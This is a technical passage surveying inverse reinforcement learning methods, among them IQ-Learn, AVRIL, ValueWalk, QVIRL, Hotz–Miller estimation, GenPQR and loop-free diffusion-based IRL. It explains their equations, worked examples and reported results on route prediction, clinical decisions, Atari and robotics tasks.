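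In a test on a limited set of cities, with the same rich reward model throughout, maximum-margin planning predicted 46.8% of car routes exactly. The action-level model predicted 49.9%, full maximum entropy 50.1%, and the adjustable-horizon method 50.3%. Making the first choice soft therefore gave nearly all the benefit of soft choices, and the longer backward passes, which need more computation, added very little. The reward model mattered more, since the adjustable-horizon method with a linear reward matched only 45.5%. Worldwide, the final system matched 49.6% of car routes, against 42.8% for travel time with hand-designed penalties, a relative gain of 15.9%. For two-wheelers, where worldwide data weren't available, the gain was 24.1%.

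The system needs no environment queries, because the map is an accurate, deterministic model of where each turn leads. It still calls a solver for every update, but the solver needs much less computation because the method treats a driver's choices more than $H$ turns ahead as close to optimal. The human data came from trips that people had already made with navigation switched on. Few robots have such an accurate model or a similar supply of existing human data.

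Learning a reward also suits the service because Google can compute each road segment's reward once, store it, and find routes with an ordinary graph search. A policy or a table of action values would need separate entries for every destination, so the researchers decided against methods such as IQ-Learn that learn action values directly.

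## Inferring action values first

Google kept an explicit reward because it could reuse that reward for every destination. A learner with a single task can instead infer the action values first and then work out the reward. This avoids solver calls, because deriving a reward from action values takes far less computation than the reverse.

### The inverse Bellman step

The equation that defines action values can be rearranged to give the reward:

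$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Whether ordinary or soft, $V(s')$ comes directly from the Q-values in the next state, so computing the reward requires no planning.

Suppose a robot arm's cup can be high, low or set down. From the high position, the arm can lower the cup or drop it. From the low position, the arm can place the cup on the table or raise it. Dropping or placing the cup ends the task, after which the value is zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the ordinary maximum, a learner that proposes the Q-values below can compute each reward with one subtraction.

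| State | Action | Next state | Q-value | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Lower | Low | 8 | 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1 |
| High | Drop | Set down | −5 | −5 − 0 = −5 |
| Low | Place | Set down | 10 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Low | Raise | High | 6.2 | 6.2 − 0.9 × 8 = −1 |

To go in the other direction, from rewards to values, a planner first guesses that every value is zero, then improves the guess in repeated passes. The first pass gives the high position a value of −1, because it doesn't yet include the 10 for placing the cup. The second pass increases that value to 8, and only the third pass gives a value of 6.2 for raising the cup from the low position. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, reducing the error a thousandfold can take nearly 700 passes.

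The Q-values also give the likelihood of the expert's actions. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of placing a low cup is $e^{10}/(e^{10} + e^{6.2})$, or about 98%. The normaliser has two terms, one for each action, whereas a sum over trajectories would have infinitely many, because the arm can raise and lower the cup any number of times before putting it down.

The expert's actions don't determine the Q-values, however. Adding 5 to both Q-values in the low position leaves every action probability unchanged, but the reward for placing the cup rises to 15 and the reward for lowering it falls to −5.5. This is potential-based shaping again. A learner that only maximised the likelihood of the actions would be doing behaviour cloning, and the rewards it computed afterwards would be largely arbitrary. To choose among the possible rewards, IQ-Learn uses a penalty on the reward and the Bayesian methods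 use a prior.

### IQ-Learn

Maximum-entropy IRL looks for a reward under which the expert's return exceeds, by as much as possible, the best return plus entropy that any policy could get. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replace the reward in this problem with $Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. For a fixed $Q$, the best policy is then known without any search: it chooses actions in proportion to $\exp Q(s,a)$. Its return plus entropy is the soft value of the start state. The nested loops reduce to a single maximisation over $Q$:

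$$\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\varphi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a).$$

The first term favours Q-values that imply high rewards for the expert's actions. The second penalises a high soft value at the start. This value equals $\log Z$ when the dynamics are deterministic and there is no discounting. Classical IRL must plan to compute it, whereas IQ-Learn computes it directly from the current Q-function. The factor $1-\gamma$ appears because the expert's average uses discounted visit weights that sum to one. The function $\varphi$ keeps the rewards from growing without limit, and a common choice is $\varphi(x) = x - x^2/4\alpha$, which penalises squared rewards.

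IQ-Learn takes the expert's transitions as input and can also use the agent's own. Each update is a gradient step on $Q$. The output is a Q-function, which can be used to compute a policy and a reward for any transition. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in $Q$, so every local maximum is a global maximum when $Q$ is a table with one entry for each state-action pair. That guarantee doesn't extend to the weights of a neural network.

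In the offline version, which uses only the expert's data, the average of $V(s) - \gamma V(s')$ over the demonstrations replaces the start-state term. With the squared penalty, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big] - \frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, the same quantity that behaviour cloning maximises. The dynamics therefore affect the result only through the penalty.

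This works well for imitation. With one expert trajectory on each of five simulated locomotion tasks, IQ-Learn achieved 93% to 100% of the expert's return, while GAIL achieved 4% to 92%. The largest problems were Atari games played from screen images, with 20 demonstrations each. IQ-Learn matched the expert on Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout after about 300,000 environment steps, whereas ordinary Q-learning with the true reward needs more than a million.

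### The accuracy of IQ-Learn's rewards

Q-values can produce a good policy but a poor estimate of the reward. The policy depends on differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state, while the reward depends on the difference between one state's Q-value and the next state's value. If an agent earns about 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, its Q-values are close to 100, so a 1% error in a Q-value is about as large as the reward.

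The penalty can also favour a misleading reward. In the three-state example, suppose the expert lowers the cup and then places it. Shaping can change the rewards to roughly zero for both of these actions, about −13 for dropping the cup and −3.8 for raising it. The shaped reward predicts the expert's choices exactly as well as the original and has almost no penalty, so it scores better under the offline objective. But an engineer reading it would see almost no reward for putting the cup on the table.

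Garg and colleagues offer evidence that the rewards are better than this in practice. On Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, the learned rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. However, this result covers a single locomotion task, and a correlation ignores any constant added to every reward. When an episode ends as soon as the robot falls, such a constant changes how much staying upright is worth. Garg and colleagues also acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the dynamics of the training environment, which makes them hard to transfer to another.

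Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to implicit rewards in general. They argue that a reward recovered offline from Q-values can be evaluated only at points in the demonstrations, and only approximately, because the calculation depends on the next state. This makes it poorly suited to their aim of understanding a doctor's priorities.

### AVRIL

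Chan and van der Schaar also wanted a distribution over rewards, but Ramachandran and Amir's sampler would have needed too many solver calls for problems that require neural networks. Their alternative, approximate variational reward imitation learning (AVRIL), trains two networks together. A reward encoder outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution for the reward, and a Q-network scores the actions. The input is a log of what the demonstrator saw and did, without any access to the environment. Each gradient step updates both networks to increase

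$$\sum_{(s,a,s',a')} \Big[\log \pi_Q(a \mid s) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R(s,a)) \,\|\, p(R(s,a))\big) + \lambda \log q\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the Boltzmann likelihood of the action. The second keeps the encoder's distribution $q$ close to the prior $p$, and the third makes the reward implied by the Q-network probable under $q$. Because $a'$ is the action the demonstrator took next, computing the implied reward doesn't require a maximum over actions.

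The main test used hospital records of intensive care patients. The learner had to predict each day whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator and, in a harder version, whether they would also give antibiotics. AVRIL had the highest accuracy in both versions, but all the methods performed similarly. Its learned reward for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. A new policy trained offline on the learned reward did almost as well as AVRIL's own policy. On simulated control tasks, AVRIL reached the demonstrator's level, though it sometimes needed more demonstrations than methods designed only for imitation. Bajgar and colleagues ran it for comparison in 2024 and report that it took one to five minutes to train on those tasks.

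AVRIL's measure of uncertainty is much less reliable. Each Q-function corresponds to one reward, so a single Q-network can't represent a distribution over rewards. Chan and van der Schaar call their joint training of the two "theoretically suspect" for this reason. The third term also shrinks the variance, because a narrow distribution centred on the implied reward gives that reward a higher density. With a standard normal prior and a distribution centred on the implied reward, the optimal variance is $1-\lambda$, however many demonstrations there are.

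*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) found this sensitivity in a nine-state grid. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the distribution stayed close to the prior. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the standard deviation fell below 0.001 in eight of the nine states, although it should have been in the tens. The value of $\lambda$ at which the distribution collapses depends on the prior and on how the terms are added up, and the 2021 paper doesn't explain how to choose it.

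### ValueWalk

ValueWalk, the sampler that Bajgar and colleagues proposed in 2024, returns to Markov chain Monte Carlo but walks through Q-values instead of rewards. For a small environment with known dynamics, it takes the demonstrations and a prior over rewards, and each step works as follows:

1. Propose a new Q-value for every state and action.
2. Compute the implied rewards with a matrix multiplication, $R = (I - \gamma \bar P)Q$, where $\bar P$ gives the probability of moving from one state-action pair to the next when the agent follows the best policy for $Q$.
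3. Multiply the prior density of those rewards by $\det(I - \gamma \bar P)$ and by the Boltzmann likelihood of the expert's actions.
4. Use the result to accept or reject the proposal, and keep the Q-values and rewards as a pair.

The determinant converts a density over rewards into a density over Q-values. If the best actions in the three-state example are to lower the cup and place it, the determinant is 1. If they are to lower it and raise it forever, the determinant is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, so a small range of rewards corresponds to a range of Q-values about five times as large. Without the correction, the sampler would draw these rewards about five times too often. However, Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the correction made little difference to their samples.

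For step 1, ValueWalk uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of the log-probability to make long moves to probable values. The gradient is easy to compute because a simple formula converts Q-values to rewards. Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk makes small random changes, so successive samples are very similar, and many of them together give only as much information as one independent sample. The researchers accounted for this by measuring the time per effective sample. They also tested PolicyWalk with the Hamiltonian sampler to separate the effect of the sampler from the effect of inferring Q-values first.

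| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian sampler | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

With 144 states, the better sampler makes PolicyWalk 13 times as fast, and working with Q-values gives a further 24-fold speedup. The researchers compared the results on the smallest grid, where ValueWalk and PolicyWalk produced matching distributions.

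In continuous environments, ValueWalk samples the weights of a small neural network that represents $Q$. The largest problem was Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with eight state variables and four actions. Its network had two layers of 24 units. ValueWalk reached expert level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL on the control tasks, but training took 2 to 19 hours. The continuous version omits the determinant, and different network weights can give the same Q-values, so the proof that ValueWalk samples from the true posterior covers only the version for small environments.

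### Q-based variational IRL

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues published Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL) in August 2026. Like AVRIL, it replaces the sampler with a neural network trained by gradient descent, but it keeps a distribution over the Q-values. For each state and action, the network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. The closer two embeddings are, the more strongly their Q-values are correlated. Together, these outputs define a joint normal distribution over the Q-values of any set of states and actions.

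The correlations are needed because the reward is a difference between uncertain quantities. With one possible next state, its variance is

$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_Q^2 - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(Q(s,a), V(s')\big) + \gamma^2 \sigma_V^2.$$

Suppose $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s')$ both have a standard deviation of 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$. If they are independent, the reward has a standard deviation of about 13.5. If their correlation is 0.99, as it might be when the penalty for a step is known but the value of the goal is not, the reward's standard deviation is about 1.7.

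Calculating the reward distribution requires an approximation, because the maximum of several normal variables isn't normal. QVIRL uses a method that Charles Clark published in 1961, which takes the maximum of two variables at a time and replaces each result with a normal variable with the same mean and variance. The reward is then also normal. A second approximation gives the average Boltzmann probability of each demonstrated action without sampling. Training maximises these probabilities while keeping the reward distribution close to the prior. It produces one distribution over rewards and another over Q-values.

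Bajgar and colleagues compared the three Bayesian methods on 100 random grids of 64 states, with five demonstrations of at most five steps each. They used ValueWalk as the reference and chose AVRIL's $\lambda$ to match it as closely as possible on ten other grids.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward within the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Expert's action probability within the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
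| Distance of predicted policy from ValueWalk's (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Return of the learned policy (random = 0, optimal = 100) | 75 | 71 | −22 |

QVIRL's intervals are about as wide as they should be, and its policies are nearly as good as ValueWalk's. Its predictions of the expert's actions are less impressive, differing from ValueWalk's almost as much as AVRIL's do. In all these tests, QVIRL was given the $\beta$ that had generated the demonstrations. In a separate experiment with wrong values of $\beta$, slightly overestimating the expert's noise did less harm than underestimating it.

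A small example shows how an agent can use the uncertainty. The agent knows every reward in a grid except that of one tile, which lies on a shortcut to the goal. With the average inferred reward, the shortcut is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so the agent takes the shortcut. If the agent instead assumes a reward two standard deviations below the average, the shortcut is worth 2.7, so it takes the detour.

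QVIRL needed 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core for the grids, Lunar Lander and a simulated highway. It also learned two Atari games from screen images, the largest problem any Bayesian IRL method had handled. This took about 90 minutes of GPU time for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders. On Pong, QVIRL's average score of 19.7 was close to IQ-Learn's 20.0, but behaviour cloning also scored 19.1, so the game is too easy to show much benefit from inferring a reward. On Space Invaders, QVIRL averaged 701, close to IQ-Learn's 740 and above behaviour cloning's 597.

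The Atari results are little evidence of whether the inferred rewards were accurate, because Bajgar and colleagues measured only game scores and predictions of the expert's actions. QVIRL's average log-likelihood on held-out demonstrations was −2.09 for Pong and −5.19 for Space Invaders, far better than IQ-Learn's −12.43 and −8.99. But if these figures are averages per action, choosing uniformly at random among each game's six actions would score about −1.8, better than any of the methods. The good calibration on small grids may therefore not extend to problems of this size.

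### Next states, continuous actions and priors

The inverse Bellman step needs an average over next states, which requires a dynamics model, a simulator or recorded transitions. Learners without a model usually replace this average with the value of the single recorded next state. This is exact if the dynamics are deterministic, but otherwise the implied reward depends on which next state was sampled. Squaring that reward, as IQ-Learn's penalty does, adds $\gamma^2$ times the variance of $V(s')$ on average, so part of the penalty comes from randomness in the transitions.

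Recorded demonstrations also contain no transitions into places the expert avoided. In one of the grids Bajgar and colleagues used in 2024, the expert always walked around an obstacle with a reward of −30. AVRIL, which had no model of the dynamics, gave the obstacle about the same reward as most other tiles. The problem disappeared when the researchers gave AVRIL a model, from which it could infer that the expert had passed up a shorter route. AVRIL's encoder answers Chan and van der Schaar's objection in the sense that it can estimate the reward for any state, but its estimate for an unvisited state may be little more than the prior.

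With continuous actions, even the normaliser over actions becomes hard to compute. For a seven-joint arm with ten settings per joint, the sum would have 10 million terms in every state. ValueWalk suggests sampling actions when there are few action dimensions and leaves larger action spaces to future work. All the experiments with AVRIL and QVIRL used discrete actions.

IQ-Learn handles continuous actions by training a separate policy network with soft actor-critic and estimating the soft value as the policy's average of $Q(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. This estimate equals the log of the normaliser only if the policy is optimal for $Q$, and is too low otherwise. In the low position of the three-state example, the soft value is 10.02, but an untrained policy that picks each action half the time would give an estimate of 8.79. The implied reward for lowering the cup would then be about 0.1 instead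 of −1. With continuous actions, the learner also takes one policy step after each update of $Q$, which brings back some of the reinforcement learning the method was supposed to avoid.

The Bayesian methods also have to convert between rewards and values to apply the prior. A designer can say that the penalty for tilting the cup is probably between 1 and 5 per step, but would struggle to state a sensible prior for Q-values, because they also depend on the dynamics and on everything that happens later. ValueWalk uses a determinant to convert the prior over rewards into a prior over Q-values. QVIRL derives a reward distribution from the Q-values and compares it with the prior.

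On a small grid, QVIRL can make this comparison over every state and action. In continuous environments, it compares the distributions only on batches of transitions, and an adjustable weight determines how much the prior counts relative to the demonstrations. The width of the reward distribution depends partly on that weight. The researchers checked its calibration against a reference sampler only on grids, where they didn't need the weight. The Atari priors also took considerable work to design. They combine separate rules for comparing image patches, motion and overall layout, in proportions set by hand for each game.

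## Estimating the expert's policy once

IQ-Learn and the Bayesian methods search for Q-values that explain the demonstrations by revising a guess many times. With enough demonstrations, a learner can skip most of that search, because how often an expert chooses each action shows how the values of the actions differ. Economists were using this fact by 1993 to avoid the nested loops that make IRL slow.

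### Dynamic discrete choice

In 1987, John Rust published a model of how Harold Zurcher, who maintained a fleet of buses, decided when to replace an engine. Replacing an engine costs a lot now but saves money later, so the decision is a small MDP. Rust wanted to infer its rewards from the replacement records. Economists call this kind of model a dynamic discrete choice model.

An agent who always maximises a fixed reward would treat every engine with the same mileage alike, but real decisions vary. Rust explained the variation with shocks. Each time the agent decides, every action $a$ gets an extra amount of utility $\varepsilon(a)$, which the agent sees and the economist doesn't (perhaps a mechanic happens to be free that week). The agent picks the action with the largest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$. If the shocks are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve,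 then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \big(Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)\big)\Big] = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a) + 0.577.$$

These are the Boltzmann policy and the soft value, up to a constant that doesn't affect choices. For every set of reward parameters it tries, Rust's nested fixed point algorithm repeats the soft backward pass until the values converge. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) that, for a linear reward, the algorithm is equivalent to maximum causal entropy IRL and follows the same gradient.

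The two fields still interpret the randomness differently. Rust's agent never makes a mistake, and its choices look random only to someone who can't see the shocks. In robotics, the same probabilities usually describe a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

### Values from choice frequencies

V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 how to run the choice formula backwards. The denominator is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels from the ratio of two probabilities:

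$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s).$$

If a fleet manager keeps engines of a certain age 80% of the time and replaces them 20% of the time, keeping is worth $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.386$ more than replacing. Calculating this difference doesn't require solving a control problem.

To estimate reward parameters, the Hotz–Miller method first estimates the agent's policy $\hat\pi$ from the data. It then uses the soft values of that fixed policy instead of the optimal soft values for each candidate reward:

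$$Q^{\hat\pi}(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\hat\pi}(s',a') - \log \hat\pi(a' \mid s')\big].$$

This equation has no maximum or log-sum-exp, so it is linear in the reward. With $r_\theta = \theta \cdot f$, the solution has the form $\theta \cdot F(s,a) + h(s,a)$, where $F$ is the discounted sum of features collected under $\hat\pi$ and $h$ is the sum of its future entropy. A learner can compute $F$ and $h$ by evaluating the fixed policy $\hat\pi$ once, then fit $\theta$ much as in ordinary logistic regression, with no solver calls.

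If $\hat\pi$ is exactly the expert's policy and the expert is soft-optimal, the substitution introduces no error. Otherwise, errors in $\hat\pi$ pass into $F$ and $h$, and then into the reward. To correct this, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed in 2002 using the policy implied by the fitted reward as the new $\hat\pi$ and repeating the process. Sanghvi and colleagues note that this converges to Rust's answer if the first estimate is close enough to the optimal policy.

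### The reward as the solution of a linear equation

Hotz and Miller's method still needs a list of features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents a method, GenPQR, that recovers a reward for every state and action without one. It starts from the log of the expert's policy, which is the soft Q-value minus the soft value. Writing out the Q-value and rearranging gives

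$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

A classifier trained to predict the expert's action supplies $\log \pi$. The last two terms are potential-based shaping, so the expert's behaviour can't reveal $V$, and someone has to supply one more fact for each state. GenPQR takes this as the average reward $g(s)$ under a reference policy $\mu$ that the designer chooses. In the simplest case, $\mu$ always picks the same action, such as doing nothing, and the designer sets its reward to zero. Averaging the equation above over $\mu$ and solving for $V(s)$ gives

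$$V(s) = g(s) - \sum_a \mu(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu,\, s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

This is the ordinary value equation for the fixed policy $\mu$, with everything before the last term acting as its reward. It is linear and has exactly one bounded solution.

Suppose an expert in a single state chooses between two actions 80% and 20% of the time, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The designer fixes the second action's reward at 0. The equation becomes $V = -\log 0.2 + 0.9V$, so $V = 1.609/0.1 = 16.09$. The first action's reward is $\log 0.8 + 16.09 - 0.9 \times 16.09 = -0.223 + 1.609 = 1.386$, or $\log 4$. An agent that chooses between rewards of 1.386 and 0 at every step picks the first with probability $4/5$, as the expert does.

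Setting $V$ to zero instead makes the reward equal to $\log \pi$, or $-0.223$ and $-1.609$ in the example. This reward only restates the behaviour, but it is enough for comparing policies. Under either reward, always taking the first action gives a return 13.86 higher than always taking the second. The paper proves that the difference in return between any two policies is the same under both rewards, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor don't change. Anyone who only wants to compare policies in the original environment can therefore skip the search for $V$.

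The designer's choice of $g$ starts to matter in a new environment. Suppose the reference action is waiting, which the designer values at 0 everywhere, but its true reward is $-1$ per step when the cup is over a hot stove. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the soft value over the stove is 10 too high. The inferred reward is then 9 too low for moving the cup over the stove and 10 too high for moving it away. In the old environment, the two errors cancel after discounting. If a new arm drifts off the stove while waiting, the agent never receives the extra 10 and will avoid the stove far more than it should.

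### Classification and regression in practice

For large state spaces, GenPQR replaces the exact solution with regressions on the expert's recorded transitions:

1. Train a classifier on the expert's states and actions, and take the log of its probabilities, $\log \hat\pi(a \mid s)$.
2. Start with a function $U(s,a) = 0$. In each round, fit a new $U$ to the targets $\log \hat\pi(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s')\, U(s',a')$.
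3. Output the reward $\hat r(s,a) = U(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s)\, U(s,a') + g(s)$.

The soft value $V(s)$ is $-\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,U(s,a)$, so fitting $U$ also gives $V$. In the one-state example, $U$ is $-14.71$ for the first action and $-16.09$ for the second, and their difference is again 1.386. Working with state-action pairs lets the regression use every transition, whereas DeepPQR, an earlier method from 2020, fits its value function only to transitions where the expert took the reference action.

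The experiments used a simulated task with five state variables and five actions. The results below use 1,000 demonstrations of ten steps each and are averaged over 100 random seeds.

| Method | Mean squared error of reward | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| GenPQR, neural regression | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| DeepPQR | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| GenPQR, boosted trees | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 1.17 | 0.35 |
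| AIRL | 2.17 | −0.01 |
| Log of the policy | 3.40 | 0.37 |

The gap to the older IRL methods is less impressive than it looks. AIRL's reward depended only on the state, so it couldn't have matched a true reward that depends on the action, and the researchers scored maximum-entropy IRL on its Q-values rather than on a reward. DeepPQR is the fairer comparison. It took its policy from AIRL, whereas GenPQR's best result used behaviour cloning. Given the same AIRL policy, GenPQR's error was 0.63, so much of its lead came from a better classifier. The boosted trees did worse than DeepPQR, which shows how much depends on the regression too. (The neural version ran only eight rounds, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ that can leave up to 43% of the initial error in $U$, though any part that is equal across actions cancels from the reward.)

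GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR is clearest when the reference action is rare. As the number of actions grew from 5 to 40 with the same amount of data, the number of times the expert took the reference action fell from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

Another experiment, with 20 actions, replaced the assumption about a reference action with a second dataset, which recorded states and noisy measurements of the reward but not the actions taken. The first dataset gives the policy and the second gives the average reward in each state, but neither determines the reward alone. With 5,000 extra trajectories, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when GenPQR used the reference action. With only 100, there was no gain. For a robot, the reward measurements might come from people rating what they see, which would require more human queries.

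In all these tests, the agent followed the soft-optimal model exactly for its true reward. If a person doesn't, the method still returns a reward, since any policy that gives every action nonzero probability is soft-optimal for some reward. A good fit to the behaviour therefore can't show that the model is right.

### Confidence intervals

Economists usually want to know how far an estimate could be off, but non-Bayesian IRL methods seldom report this. The usual formulas for standard errors fail when a flexible classifier supplies $\log \pi$, because such models are biased towards smooth answers and the bias can shrink more slowly than the sampling noise. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) correct for this in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They train the classifier and the regressions on one part of the data, measure the prediction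 errors on the rest, and use those errors to adjust the estimate. They give more weight to errors in situations that the policy being evaluated would reach more often than the expert did.

In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction cut the bias in the estimated value of a fixed policy from 0.082 to 0.014. The 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time for the fixed policy and 94% for an agent that adapts after losing some of its options. With 2,500 trajectories, the rate for the adapting agent fell to 90%.

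Van der Laan and colleagues also studied couples' choices about contraception, the application in Hotz and Miller's paper, using records of 2,104 couples. They estimated the effect of making sterilisation unavailable. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the expected discounted number of births changed by −0.004, with an interval from −0.019 to 0.011. The model predicts that most couples who would have chosen sterilisation would use temporary contraception instead.

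The same analysis finds that losing the option raises the value of the couples' behaviour by 0.385 (0.331 to 0.440). This is odd for people who are supposed to choose well, but it can happen because "value" here counts rewards and leaves out the shocks. In the one-state example, the expert earns $0.8 \times 1.386 = 1.11$ per step on average, and removing the second action raises this to 1.39. With the shocks included, the expert's value per step is $\log 5 = 1.61$, and removing the action lowers it to 1.39. Whether the restriction helps depends on whether the 20% of choices that went to the second action were mistakes or were made for reasons the analyst can't see. Choice data alone can't settle that, and the confidence interval doesn't account for this uncertainty.

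The intervals also do not account for a wrong discount factor, which the method takes as given. In a second application, on 731 episodes of illness among employed people, the researchers set the reward for going to work without seeing a doctor to zero. The inferred reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor on the first day was 0.18 with a discount factor of 0.90 and 0.86 with 0.99. Comparisons between policies were much less sensitive to the discount factor, and the estimated effect of restricting early doctor visits on value changed only from 0.38 to 0.41.

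### Loop-free IRL

Classification suits a short list of actions, but a robot arm's velocities vary continuously. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles this case with a diffusion policy, which generates an action by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Training adds noise to the expert's actions and teaches a network to predict that noise. Up to a scaling factor, the prediction gives the direction in which the log-probability of an action rises fastest.

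That direction is useful because $V(s)$ doesn't depend on the action. Differentiating $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ with respect to $a$ gives

$$\nabla_a \log \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla_a Q(s,a),$$

and the normaliser is gone. Suppose the expert's tilt varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The gradient of the log-probability at tilt $a$ is $-a/0.04 = -25a$, and integrating it gives $Q = -12.5a^2$ plus a constant. The constant can differ from state to state, and the later stages have to choose it.

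The method trains each network once and then freezes it:

1. **Q-values.** A network learns a $Q$ whose gradient matches the diffusion policy's. A second training term asks the expert's action to score higher than slightly altered copies of it by a set margin.
2. **Soft values.** A second network learns $V$ by minimising the average of $e^z - z - 1$, where $z = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ and the actions come from a reference policy, often a uniform one. The minimum is where $e^z$ averages 1, which makes $V$ the log of the average of $\exp Q$.
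3. **Offsets.** A third network adds an offset $b(s)$ to both $Q$ and $V$. It chooses the offsets that keep the implied rewards small and make the value zero once an episode has ended. The method then fits $V$ again.
4. **Rewards.** A final network learns the reward from $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$, the inverse Bellman step.

The margin in the first stage doesn't quite fit the model. A noisy expert who tilts the cup by 0.1 has passed up better actions nearby, but the margin pushes the network to rate those actions no better than the one chosen. The method is also sensitive to the size of the margin. On the smallest maze, policies trained on the inferred reward succeeded 98% of the time with a margin of 1, but only 57% with 0.5 and 61% with 2.

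The third stage plays the same role as $g(s)$ in GenPQR. GenPQR requires the designer to supply a fact about the reward, whereas this stage sets the offset by favoring small rewards, much like IQ-Learn's penalty. This is convenient when nobody knows a suitable fact, but it is no more likely to recover the true reward. Leaving out the offset lowered performance across the tasks tested, so some sensible choice is better than whatever constant the first stage produces.

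Chen and colleagues compared their method with eight others on three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot pushing a T-shaped block, and a robotic hand turning a pen. The times below include training the diffusion policy. The fastest competitor is usually not the one with the best correlation.

| Task | Hours, loop-free | Hours, fastest other | Correlation, loop-free | Correlation, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
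| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Medium maze | 1.07 | 2.65 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Pushing a block | 0.62 | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Hand and pen | 1.71 | 3.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The method was 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor. ML-IRL, which had the second-best average correlation, took 9.8 hours on the small maze. These times are for a fixed number of training steps, so they don't measure how long each method takes to reach a given quality. The method outputs only a reward, and getting a policy from it takes another reinforcement learning run, whereas AIRL and ML-IRL train a policy while learning the reward.

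The learned reward's correlation with the true reward averaged 0.77 over the six tasks, against 0.69 for ML-IRL, 0.66 for AIRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. IQ-Learn's 0.99 on Hopper therefore doesn't generalise. A high correlation didn't guarantee a useful reward. On the large maze the correlation was 0.84, but a policy trained on the learned reward succeeded only 31% of the time.

The method, which Chen and colleagues describe as fully offline, makes no environment queries during training, but it learns from demonstrations and from transitions that someone must first collect with the reference policy. It used 2,000 demonstrations for each maze, although only 19 for the kitchen. Performance fell when the researchers kept only half of the demonstrations, and fell again when they kept a quarter.

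### Rare actions

All these methods get rewards from the logarithm of a probability, and taking the logarithm magnifies errors in small probabilities. If the expert takes an action 20% of the time, a learner that sees 1,000 decisions in the same state can estimate the action's log-probability with a standard error of about 0.06. For an action with a probability of 0.1%, the standard error is about 1, and there is a 37% chance that the data contain no example of it, in which case counting would give a reward of minus infinity. The GenPQR experiments avoid this by raising every estimated probability to at least about 1%, which turns a true log-probability of −6.9 into −4.6.

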